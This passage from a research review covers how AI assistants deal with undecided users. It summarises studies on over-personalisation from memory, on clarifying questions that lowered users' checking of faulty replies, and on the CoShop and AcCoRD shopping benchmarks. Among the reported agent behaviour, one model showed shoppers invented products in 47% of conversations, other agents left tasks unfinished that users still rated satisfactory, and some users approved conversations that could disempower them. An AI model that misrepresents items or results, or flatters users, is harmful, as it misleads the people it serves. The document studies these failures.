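| Ignore the preference | 86% | 6% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Use it alongside general suggestions | 100% | 84% | 78% | 34% | 58% |
| Let it determine the response | 98% | 24% | 82% | 96% | 82% |

Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did worst of all. In a harder test with three to eight irrelevant preferences, Qwen2.5-7B ignored all of them in 12% of cases and GPT-5 in none, which fits the claim better. People ignored all of them in 75% of cases. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are more than a year old, but the results show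 that greater ability had not solved the problem.

Telling a model to be careful doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers collected failures from a commercial assistant and tested models on them with several prompts. With a plain prompt, the models handled every memory correctly in 48% of cases. A prompt that told them to judge whether each memory applied reduced this to 13%. PrefEval's reminder had worked because the preference was always relevant in its tests.

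Their own method reached 73%. For each way of using the memories, it predicts how a user who wanted that would have phrased the request, and compares this with the actual wording. For example, a user who wanted energetic music to fall asleep to would probably have said so. The method also ranks how plausible each intention is given the memories, then picks the one with the best combined rank. This is a sensible way to find a hidden intention, but it is riskier with an undecided user, because it treats vague wording as evidence of a definite intention.

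*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "over-personalization tax": models that become better at using information about a user may also become more likely to overuse it. The paper distinguishes four forms of overuse, which are mentioning the same interest too often, revealing something sensitive, bringing personal details into a request that doesn't need them, and flattering the user. Its benchmark simulates 200 users from more than a million anonymised social-media events. Adding a memory module reduced over-personalisation in some models and increased it in others, so the tax is not inevitable.

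### What people think of answers based on their own memories

The strongest test of over-personalisation is to ask the people whose memories the assistant uses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 821 judgements from 87 people, who supplied requests and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each request, the same model wrote one answer with the nine most relevant memories and one without any. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

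| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories brought no clear benefit on average, and pushing the model to use them made the results worse. But the effect varied by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memories more often when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote them, and less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The researchers picked requests for which memories changed the answer substantially, so the figures do not describe everyday use, where memories may often make little difference.

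Automatic judges chose personalised answers much more often than participants did. When participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a standard reward model with access to the memories. A developer who used either judge as the reward in training would probably get an assistant that personalises more than its users want.

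Ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, rising to 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and falling to 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of these changes are surely ordinary inconsistency, but others may come from people who had not settled what they wanted from the answer. The researchers therefore trained and tested their own reward model only on the 291 strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them. This is reasonable if the aim is a clean signal, but it removes the users who were least sure, so the result provides little evidence about how to serve them.

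### When the history doesn't settle the question

Even a memory system that works perfectly has little relevant history to use when people who don't yet know what they want bring it a new kind of task. Someone who has used an assistant only for programming may ask it to help with a eulogy. A program that always fetches the nine closest memories will still fetch nine, perhaps including a preference for short answers and bullet points. Purchase histories, which the CoShop experiment gives to shopping agents, have the same weakness when people buy something unfamiliar.

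The second problem is that an assistant can use an old preference to settle a question the user wanted to keep open. If the traveller who cannot decide between rest and sightseeing spent three previous trips in museums, an assistant that remembers this will probably plan a weekend of museums. The traveller may accept the plan, as the assistant predicted, but never consider a restful weekend, which they might have preferred if they had seen both options.

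Accepting the plan also adds a fourth museum trip to the history. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe personalisation as improving through this kind of loop, in which the assistant acts on its picture of the user and the results refine that picture. For an undecided user, the same loop can turn an early guess into what looks like a firm preference. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that recommender systems can influence people's ratings and opinions.

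Accounting for how preferences change over time solves part of the problem. PersonaMem-v3 separates lasting preferences from short-term ones, such as an interest in hotels that ends with the trip, and requires much more evidence for the lasting ones. It treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change of mind. These rules can remove an outdated preference, but because they rely on past behaviour, they can't detect that a user is hesitating over a choice they haven't made yet. Users' goals can also change within a single conversation, a case that Drift-Bench++ tests.

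RPEval's middle option, which uses a preference alongside general suggestions, comes closest to what the traveller needs. The assistant could offer one weekend of museums and one by the sea. GPT-4.1 chose this option correctly in 34% of cases and GPT-5 in 58%, while the other two models did much better. None of the three options lets the assistant ask whether the old preference still applies.

### Habits that may carry over

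A defender of personalisation could reply that a traveller's history reveals more than tastes. It may show that the traveller is an architect, likes to compare options side by side, or gets impatient with long explanations. The assistant could use this to decide how to help without deciding what the traveller should want. For example, it could show an architect two contrasting floor plans instead of the two photographs it would show somebody else.

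Xu and colleagues' classification supports this reply. It describes behavioural preferences, which concern how people communicate and reason, as "often stable across tasks", and tastes in particular topics as varying more with the situation. However, Xu and colleagues do not test this claim.

Ryan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that something about the user carries over from one subject to another. In the dataset of everyday requests, where one person's conversations could cover many subjects, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional past choice. But the tests with more past choices could include only people who had made that many, so part of the rise may come from differences between frequent and occasional users.

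The written personas support the same conclusion. Most described how a person likes information presented, such as in depth, with a clear structure or with high accuracy, rather than what they like to read about. Ryan and colleagues compared personas from the other dataset with what the same people had said they wanted from a chatbot. For the largest model, GPT-4o-mini judged 56% of personas to be a strong match, but it also judged 46–47% to be a strong match when they were paired with a random person. The personas therefore contained some information about the individual, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

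This evidence makes it plausible that working habits carry over to new tasks, but it does not show that an assistant's knowledge of those habits helps undecided users. Researchers could test this by giving one assistant information about only a user's habits and expertise, and another information about the user's past tastes as well. They could then compare how many options each user considered and whether they were still happy with their choice a week later.

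## How answering questions changes the way users check answers

Clarifying questions can improve what an assistant produces, as M R and colleagues found with their photographs, but they may also lead people to check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, a study of 180 people by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), those who had answered questions spent less time on the assistant's replies and accepted more of them, including faulty ones.

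### Following the preference but breaking the requirement

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds for cycling, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and booking a dinner for six. Every decision had three parts, each combining a hard requirement with an open preference. A written brief listing the requirements stayed on screen throughout.

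With the smart lock, for example, the brief said that the lock had to be installed within a week, but not whether the participant would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants first answered questions about two of the three parts, choosing between two ready-made answers that each gave a benefit and a drawback. The other half received a reply straight away.

The replies came from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. For someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves, the correct paragraph recommended doing so at no cost and said the job could be finished within five days. The faulty paragraph made the same recommendation but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive, so it followed the stated preference equally well but broke the deadline. Similarly, a group that preferred an early dinner might get an early booking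 split between a table for four and a table for two, when the brief required a single table.

Every participant saw three replies, one correct and two with a single fault each. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part the questions had covered and the other was in the part they had not. Zheng and colleagues rotated the 18 possible faults so that each appeared equally often in covered and uncovered parts. Participants then either accepted the reply or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. The instructions were to compare each reply with the requirements and their own preferences, and did not mention errors.

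### Less time, more acceptance

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty replies where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty replies where the participant later reported noticing it | 50% | 40% | No |
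| "Understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

The review times exclude the time participants spent answering questions. The replies were about 200 words long, which takes most people a little under a minute to read, so many participants in the question group probably read them only once. The question group also reviewed correct replies faster than the other group (53.3 seconds against 75.5), so the other group's extra work on faults does not fully explain the difference.

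Some of the extra acceptance is a real benefit, because without questions the program picked each preference at random, and about half the time it recommended something the participant would not have chosen. Requests for a different option fell from 19% of replies to 11% when the assistant had asked questions. Acceptance rose about as much for correct replies as for faulty ones, which suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept replies in general, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. When Zheng and colleagues analysed only the faulty paragraph, participants left it alone 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

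There is clearer evidence of reduced scrutiny within the question group:

| Faulty replies | No questions | Fault in a part not asked about | Fault in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph alone | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later reported noticing it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Participants who were asked questions were more likely to let a fault through in the parts the assistant had asked about. In the other parts, they treated faults much as the no-question group did. The differences between the last two columns are significant except in the bottom row, which covers the faults participants said they had noticed. They reported this only after the researchers had explained each fault, so hindsight may have affected their reports. In 24% of the cases where participants said they had noticed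 a fault, they had still left the paragraph alone.

### When a matter seems settled

Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly through *conversational grounding*, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. In the standard account, *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Brennan argue that a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the listener has shown that they understood it, for instance by nodding, repeating it or giving a fitting answer. Both people continue until they believe that the understanding is "sufficient for current purposes", and they try to minimise their joint effort.

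In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a speaker gives a book number as "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the speaker says yes. This exchange shows that the listener heard the number correctly, but not that it is the number of the right book.

A clarifying question can create the same gap. The assistant asks who should fit the lock, the user says they will, and the reply recommends that they fit it themselves. The user now has good evidence that the assistant understood their answer, and may feel the installation is settled even though nobody has checked the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues call this feeling "perceived task resolution". It fits the finding that participants felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not trust the assistant significantly more.

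Language models may give users few other signs of understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) counts clarification, acknowledgement and follow-up questions as grounding acts, and Zheng and colleagues cite its finding that models produce far fewer of these acts than people do. Developers have good reason to want more of them, but the experiment suggests that users can overestimate how much understanding these acts show.

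The experiment cannot establish that grounding was the cause, because the questions also changed the content of the replies. Each reply followed the participant's own choices in the parts the assistant had asked about and a random choice in the rest. People may look less critically at a recommendation they like. Participants had also already thought about two of the three parts, which could have saved time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that grounding and personalisation worked together, and argue that personalisation alone may not explain why participants saw less need to check the reply as a whole. But a reply that suits someone in two of its three parts could easily seem more careful throughout.

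Two other experiments suggest that personalisation does not generally make people less critical:

- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots used a survey about the participant or memories of earlier sessions. Afterwards, participants judged AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those with a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions, although an exploratory analysis found that the memory group accepted more plausible ones.
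- Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation, sometimes with comparisons from the participant's job or hobbies. Most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, but these comparisons made no detectable difference to how many did.

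Neither experiment rules out personalisation as the explanation, because using somebody's background is different from recommending the option they chose a minute ago. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding two groups. People in the first would state their preferences days in advance, then receive matching replies without answering any questions just beforehand. People in the second would answer the questions, then receive randomly chosen options.

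### What satisfaction ratings leave out

Both groups received the same proportion of faulty replies, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. Their higher satisfaction is reasonable to the extent that the replies suited them better. But a developer who looked only at satisfaction would see the improvement and miss that this group also accepted more faults.

In other settings, satisfaction is even weaker evidence that the assistant did its job. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations in which AI agents served simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agents had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfactory and 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating was practically no evidence of success. A language model that could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions was a better judge. In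 a larger set where 40.2% of conversations had failed, only 20% of those it approved had failed. The raters were reading about somebody else's problem, whereas a real customer would eventually find out whether the refund had arrived. But people who had used AI maths tutors themselves also gave many conversations at least eight out of ten, and 38.7% of those had ended with a wrong answer.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. It reports that some users were unhappy with tasks the agent had fully completed, while others thought a failed task was done.

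Users can also approve of conversations in which they lose control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The paper suggests this may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, or a lasting human wish to defer to others. Users who do not yet know what they want may be especially easy to satisfy in the short term, because they have little to compare the result with. A later design proposal treats such false satisfaction as a failure in its own right.

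### What an undecided user might miss

Participants in the lock experiment could find every fault by comparing the reply with the brief. Someone who does not yet know what they want has no brief to check against, and may have to find out by reacting to a result.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine programmers graded a language model's outputs, including lists of names it had extracted from tweets, and several added or changed their criteria as they went. Two had planned to reject any list containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more examples they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it". Some of these changes may have been compromises with what the model could manage, so looking at results may lower people's standards as well as reveal them.

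Research on product search supports the same conclusion. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who wants cheap, unfurnished accommodation near the university. A program asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but says "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. The program then favours an apartment 14 minutes away over an unfurnished studio five minutes away, which costs the same and would have suited her better. If the program had shown her a furnished room instead of asking that question, she could have objected to the furniture. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani) reports a user study in which people who criticised examples made accurate choices almost three times as often as people who filled in a form, with only slightly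 more effort.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, also start from the idea that users often have to explore possible outcomes before they know what they want. If that is right, the experiment by Zheng and colleagues is worrying, because a question that leads people to spend less time on the result could also take away a chance to discover a preference.

Suppose the assistant asks the undecided traveller whether the weekend in Lisbon should be for resting or sightseeing. The traveller picks resting, mainly to get on with it, and gets a plan full of beaches and long lunches. The plan matches the answer, so the traveller skims it and books. Without the question, the assistant might have guessed at a mixture of both, and the traveller might have noticed that they were most looking forward to the one morning in a museum. Asking turned a passing thought into an instruction, and the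 assistant would probably treat it as final, since Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm ones.

Zheng and colleagues did not test this inference. Their scenarios came with the requirements already written, and participants did not have to use the lock or eat the dinner. Each question offered two answers, so undecided participants still had to choose one. The researchers did not measure how firmly participants held their choices or whether they had formed them on the spot. Participants may have asked for a different option less often because the questions had met their needs, or because they spent too little time with the reply to develop new ones. The questions may also have helped some participants make up their minds, since each answer spelled out a drawback they might not have considered.

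The planted faults make it hard to say how large the effect would be in everyday use. Two-thirds of the replies contained a planted fault, which is probably more than people would normally meet, but every planted fault contradicted a line in the brief. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind and only one found a factual error. Everyday users may also have less to check against. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real conversations with chatbots and found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. Almost a third of those answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The conversations don't show how often users checked an answer elsewhere.

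Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, and prompt users to compare the reply with their requirements. Both measures would help with the delivery date of the mounting bracket, but they would do little for the traveller, whose plan broke no requirement. Rough drafts might help the traveller more. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an assistant produce these with comments marking its uncertainties and possible alternatives, so that users can recognise what they want before the assistant does the full task.

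Researchers could test the inference with a measure that Viappiani and colleagues used for search tools. Viappiani and colleagues let people choose with the tool, then showed them all the options in detail and counted how many switched. Researchers could repeat the lock experiment and show participants who had accepted a reply a full plan based on the answer they had turned down. If more people switched after answering questions than after receiving the same plan without being asked any, the questions would have led them to settle too early.

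## CoShop: shoppers who cannot answer every question

*Beyond expert users*, by Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin, introduces CoShop, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) whose simulated shoppers can say that they don't know yet. Participants in the smart-lock experiment had to pick one of two ready-made answers even if they had no opinion, and STaR-GATE's simulated user had an answer to everything. CoShop's shoppers start with only a few preferences and form others when the agent, the AI system that serves them, shows or explains something relevant, so an agent that only asks questions will learn little from them.

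### Search, experience and credence features

Saracay and colleagues call their model of the user CoPref. It sorts the features of a product into three types, separately for each user:

- *Search features* are those on which the user already has a preference, such as shoe size. A question is enough to find it out.
- *Experience features* are those on which the user has no view until they see examples.
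- *Credence features* are those the user doesn't understand well enough to judge from an example, so they need an explanation first.

The names come from economics. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before a purchase, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards, such as whether a car really needed a repair. These categories originally described how people find out what a product is like, while CoPref uses them to describe how people find out what they want. People can know what they want without knowing which products provide it. For example, a hiker may be certain that they want boots that last ten years but be unable to tell which ones will.

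### Buying hiking boots

CoPref keeps track of a preference state *S*ₜ, the set of features on which the user has a preference at turn *t*. After the agent's message *m*ₜ, the state becomes

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ *U*(*m*ₜ),

where *U*(*m*ₜ) is the set of features for which the message gave the right kind of help, and ∪ means that the new features join the old ones. For a search feature, any question, example or explanation will do. An experience feature needs an example whose description mentions it, and a credence feature needs an explanation.

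Suppose somebody is buying boots for a walking holiday. They will turn out to want size 42 boots that cover the ankle and have no waterproof membrane. They know their size and would recognise the right height if they saw it, but they have never heard of membranes.

| Agent's message | Preference added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Hiking boots |
| Asks about size, height and membrane | Size 42 | Hiking boots, size |
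| Describes a low shoe and an ankle-high boot | Ankle-high | Hiking boots, size, height |
| Explains that a membrane keeps rain out but makes boots warmer and slower to dry | No membrane | Hiking boots, size, height, membrane |

The shopper can answer only a third of the first message. Rewording the question about height would add nothing, and neither would showing the two boots if the agent described them only as popular with hikers. If the agent stopped after the first message, it would have to choose among all the hiking boots in size 42.

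Unlike STaR-GATE, CoShop therefore gives the agent a reason to show two contrasting options to someone who is undecided.

### Twenty-five people and a sweater

Saracay and colleagues checked the idea with 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Most were probably under 30, and seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. Participants imagined buying a sweater through an AI agent that needed their preferences on ten features, including price, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, they could write an answer, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation.

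No participant could answer all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation.

This is good evidence that questions alone leave gaps, even for an ordinary piece of clothing, but weaker evidence that the examples created the preferences that followed. The researchers counted any written answer as a newly formed preference, but a participant might have recognised an old taste or written something just to finish the form. No comparison group answered the same question a second time without help, and nobody had to buy the sweater or repeat their answers a week later. Some participants could probably have answered at once but were curious to see the examples. Participants also chose which kind of help to get, so the two percentages don't show that examples work better than explanations.

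### The shopping test

CoShop has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each one stands for a real person in data from the retailer H&M or the rating sites MovieLens and Goodreads, and each has a target, generally the last item that person bought or rated highly. The shopper's full set of preferences is simply the list of the target's features. A session has four stages:

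1. The agent and the shopper talk for up to five turns. The agent can ask 20 questions, show ten items and look up 50 in the catalogue.
2. The agent searches the catalogue by itself and can look up another 250 items.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. The shopper picks one of the five, going by the agent's descriptions and the preferences they have formed so far.

The agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the target from a catalogue of 26,637 to 39,050 items. At the start, the shopper knows one feature too few for a search to find it. Missing preferences can leave the agent not knowing what to look for and the shopper unable to recognise the target in the report. With GPT-5.2, the target reached the final five for 65% of clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it.

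A language model writes the shopper's replies and sees only the preferences formed so far, so it can't reveal a preference too early. CollabLLM's simulated user might, because it has access to the finished article.

Saracay and colleagues tested five agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent received all the shopper's preferences at the start. In the second, it had to find them out, but every feature was a search feature, so questions were enough. The third used all three types of feature. These are the average success rates across clothes, films and books:

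| Agent | All preferences given | Questions are enough | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 51.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 57.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.0% | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.3% | 33.3% | 16.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always found the right item when it had the shopper's preferences. Its success rate roughly halved when it had to ask for them, and roughly halved again when asking was no longer enough. The last two columns differ only in the types of feature, so they are the fairest test of CoPref's main idea. All five agents did worse in the last column.

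Technical failures explain some of the low scores in the first column. With films and books, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually ran out of room in its prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching without writing a report. The average decline also had exceptions. With films, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher in the last column than in the middle one, though with 100 shoppers this could be chance.

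The simulator also makes mistakes when working out which feature a question is about. In a check of 50 questions, it agreed with human judges 74% of the time. It tended to miss relevant features that a person would have found, so shoppers sometimes said they didn't know when they did. This makes questions look a little less useful than they are, in both the middle and last columns. The researchers tried to rule this out by making two agents name the feature they were asking about, but the agents got the names wrong so often that their success rates fell to 6% and 1%.

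### What the agents did with five turns

Two conversations with the same shopper show how examples can help. The target was a black cotton dress with a frilled collar for under 40 dollars, and the shopper began by asking for a simple A-line dress. GPT-5.2 used all 20 of its questions before it showed anything. It then described six black dresses in detail, and the shopper discovered they wanted a collar, a gathered waist, no stretch and a price below 40 dollars. The next search found the target.

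Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked some questions, explained a few fabrics and ended the conversation without showing any dresses. In its summary, it recorded "no strong preference" for sleeves, fastening and budget. But the shopper had said earlier that they weren't sure yet about the price. The agent had treated an unformed preference as indifference, and it never found the dress.

The simulator's design partly causes this kind of mistake. Its instructions allow a shopper who has not formed a preference to reply either "I don't know yet" or "I'm open to anything". A person who doesn't care would also give the second reply, so an agent can reasonably interpret it that way. In the sweater survey, by contrast, participants had separate answers for not knowing and not caring.

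Other habits were clearly the agents' own:

- **Ending early.** GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations and then searched the catalogue at length. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, typically used all five turns and had the highest average score.
- **Asking again.** A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. One shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt. When floral designs came up, GPT-5.2 asked eight questions in a row about whether they were "still set on" the crew neck, the short sleeves, the price and so on for the floral version.
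- **Repeating known features.** Agents showed plenty of items but mostly described the features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new.
- **Inventing items.** Claude Haiku 4.5 showed shoppers products that did not exist in 47% of its conversations.

No agent explained a technical feature without being asked. Saracay and colleagues conclude that no agent unlocked any credence features, but their transcripts contain exceptions. In both dress conversations, the shopper asked about fabrics, the agent explained them, and the shopper chose cotton, which was a credence feature for that shopper.

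The agents' instructions described all three situations and recommended a question, an example or an explanation for each. But the instructions also called for brief messages, while the simulator counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph long and covered the option the shopper would turn out to want.

### Why purchase history did not help

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b could look up everything the shopper had previously bought or rated. *Beyond expert users* reports minimal gains, but the average success rates in its results fell from 36% to 24% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 19% to 13% for gpt-oss-120b. Shoppers also formed fewer preferences during these conversations. The agents may have relied on the history instead of showing shoppers products.

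The way CoShop assigns feature types made it hard for history to help. For each feature *f* of the target, it compares how common the target's value is in the catalogue with how common it is among the shopper's past choices:

*s*(*f*) = log₂( *p*catalogue / *p*shopper ).

If the value is more than twice as common among the shopper's choices as in the catalogue, *s* is below −1 and *f* is a search feature. If it is at most half as common, or the shopper has never chosen it, *s* is at least 1 and *f* is a credence feature. Otherwise, *f* is an experience feature. Suppose 10% of the clothes in the catalogue are black. For a shopper whose target is black, colour is a search feature if 30% of their past purchases were black, an experience feature if 12% were, and a credence feature if 4% were.

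So purchase history is informative mainly about search features, which the agent could have learned by asking. On experience features, the shopper's past purchases are much like the catalogue as a whole. On credence features, they point away from the target, because the shopper has rarely or never bought anything like it in this respect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether purchase history helps real shoppers, but it illustrates what can happen when someone buys something unlike their previous purchases.

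The formula has some odd consequences. Colour is a credence feature for 29 of the 100 clothes shoppers and price for 26, so these people supposedly need a paragraph of explanation before they can name a colour or a budget. A feature can also almost never count as a search feature if at least half the catalogue shares its value, because no shopper can choose that value more than 100% of the time. Somebody who has watched hundreds of films, all in colour, still can't say they want a colour film until the agent describes one, and this applies to 97 of the 100 film shoppers.

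The formula measures how unusual a person's past choices were, which is a poor guide to what they can put into words. The sweater survey measured this directly by letting people say whether they needed help. But its participants were not the people in the shopping data, and it didn't cover films or books.

### Why fuller descriptions did

Saracay and colleagues' most successful change, and their simplest, was to replace the agents' descriptions of items during the conversation with automatic ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% and gpt-oss-120b's from 19% to 30%. Shoppers using GPT-4.1 mini had formed 61% of their preferences by the end, up from 44%.

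The fuller descriptions predictably helped, because they give the shopper more experience features to form preferences on, although the simulator reveals at most five preferences per turn. The improvement shows that the agents had been wasting their examples. However, such full descriptions would be a poor design for a shop, because the catalogues record between 77 and 102 features per item. CoShop limits the number of questions and items but not the amount of text about them, and the simulated shopper doesn't get tired of reading. A person looking at boots would learn more from a short comparison of the two features most likely to change their mind.

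The researchers also replayed the final choice to see how much it depended on the shopper's knowledge. When shoppers had complete descriptions and a full set of preferences, they picked the target from the report more often than the agent had ranked it first. If that carries over to people, helping users understand the options could improve the result even after the agent has finished searching, because users can correct its ranking. But in CoShop the full set of preferences is a list of the target's features, so a shopper who has it is unlikely to choose anything else.

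### Preferences that an option triggers

A separate benchmark, *AcCoRD* (2026), points to the same weakness. It tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-planning tasks that each require two to four bookings. Some of its simulated users have "triggered" preferences, which they form only once the agent mentions an option. For instance, someone looking for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates but want them as soon as the agent describes a shoe that has them.

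The benchmark scores how well the final purchase or booking satisfies each preference, from 0 to 1. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.80 on preferences that users already had but hadn't mentioned, and 0.23 on triggered ones. In travel, the figures were 0.88 and 0.65. The shop has 1.2 million products, while the travel tasks have only about 14 options in each category, so an agent booking travel is more likely to mention the right detail in passing or choose the right option by luck.

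*AcCoRD* also tested a different prompt, which told agents to state before each step whether they were uncertain about a relevant preference, and then to decide whether to consult the user. It found no consistent improvement across all models and both kinds of task. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on triggered preferences stayed at about 0.22, while GPT-5.1's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. An agent that looks for gaps in what the user has told it may still overlook a feature the user has never considered.

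The shopping result rests on only about 35 triggered preferences across 100 tasks, and some of these are hard to believe. In one sample task, a user who wants protein powder cares that the tub holds exactly 19 servings, but only if the agent mentions that number. CoShop is less strict, since a boot of the wrong height can still make the shopper realise which height they want.

Neither benchmark shows how well current agents do. The most recent models in the CoShop paper were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *AcCoRD* tested no newer models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Anyone can test another model with CoShop's public software, but its documentation lists no newer results. The software's default simulated shopper is now Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of gpt-oss-120b, so a new score would not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

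### The item at the end

CoPref fixes what every shopper will want before the conversation begins, even though it describes preferences as constructed. The boot buyer ends up wanting an ankle-high boot whether the agent first shows an ankle-high boot, a low shoe or ten low shoes in a row. Such preferences are closer to Simonson's dormant preferences than to Slovic's constructed ones. Fixing them also means that CoShop can't detect a pushy agent, which might change real people's minds but would fail to change these shoppers' minds.

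The fixed target also makes the score strict. A real shopper might have been just as happy with another black dress, but CoShop counts recommending it as a failure. For books, the paper's appendix describes the target as the most recent one the person had read, with no minimum rating, so an agent could fail for not recommending a book the reader disliked.

Saracay and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for similar items, but it hardly separates good choices from bad ones. A film picked at random scores 80 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's films average 86, probably because most films share most of their features, such as not involving a heist. Checking whether an agent picks the exact target is less ambiguous, though it is better for comparing agents than for judging how often they would satisfy people.

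The language model that plays the shopper can also contradict the target. In the dress conversations, the shopper asked GPT-5.2 for "nothing too fussy", though the target dress had a frilled collar and puff sleeves. It also rejected one dress for being stretchy and later said some stretch would be nice.

Finally, preferences in CoPref can only accumulate. Once the dress shopper has a limit of 40 dollars, they keep it, even when the agent finds a similar dress with the right collar for 51, which many people would at least consider. *AcCoRD* lets some of its users compromise. The user buying protein powder wants strawberry but will accept vanilla if the agent says strawberry is unavailable. However, the scenario specifies the vanilla in advance, and neither benchmark includes a user who decides halfway through that they want something else entirely.

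## Drift-Bench++: users whose goals change during the task

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can keep up with users whose goals change during a task. For example, someone shopping for black jeans may decide halfway through that grey would be better, without mentioning it. CoShop's shoppers never change their goals in this way. The simulated users in Drift-Bench++ also describe their goals badly at the start and eventually run out of patience.

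### Turning a task into a test

Drift-Bench++ adapts tasks from existing tests of AI agents. The tasks are set in an online shop and in customer service for a retailer and an airline. A program first turns each task into a list of conditions. In one shopping task, the user wants jeans that are wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control, black, size 3X-Large and under $20. Fourteen possible purchases meet all the conditions.

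The program then links this goal to others that the user might move to:

- A *refinement* adds a condition, such as faux fur.
- A *relaxation* removes one, such as the size.
- A *substitution* changes one, such as black to grey.
- A *pivot* replaces the whole task, for instance with a search for different jeans.

The agent sees a distorted version of the original goal. A language model writes a request with a particular fault, such as a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguous phrase. For the jeans, it replaced the price limit with "options that fit my budget". Because the model doesn't always produce the intended fault, each request must pass three checks:

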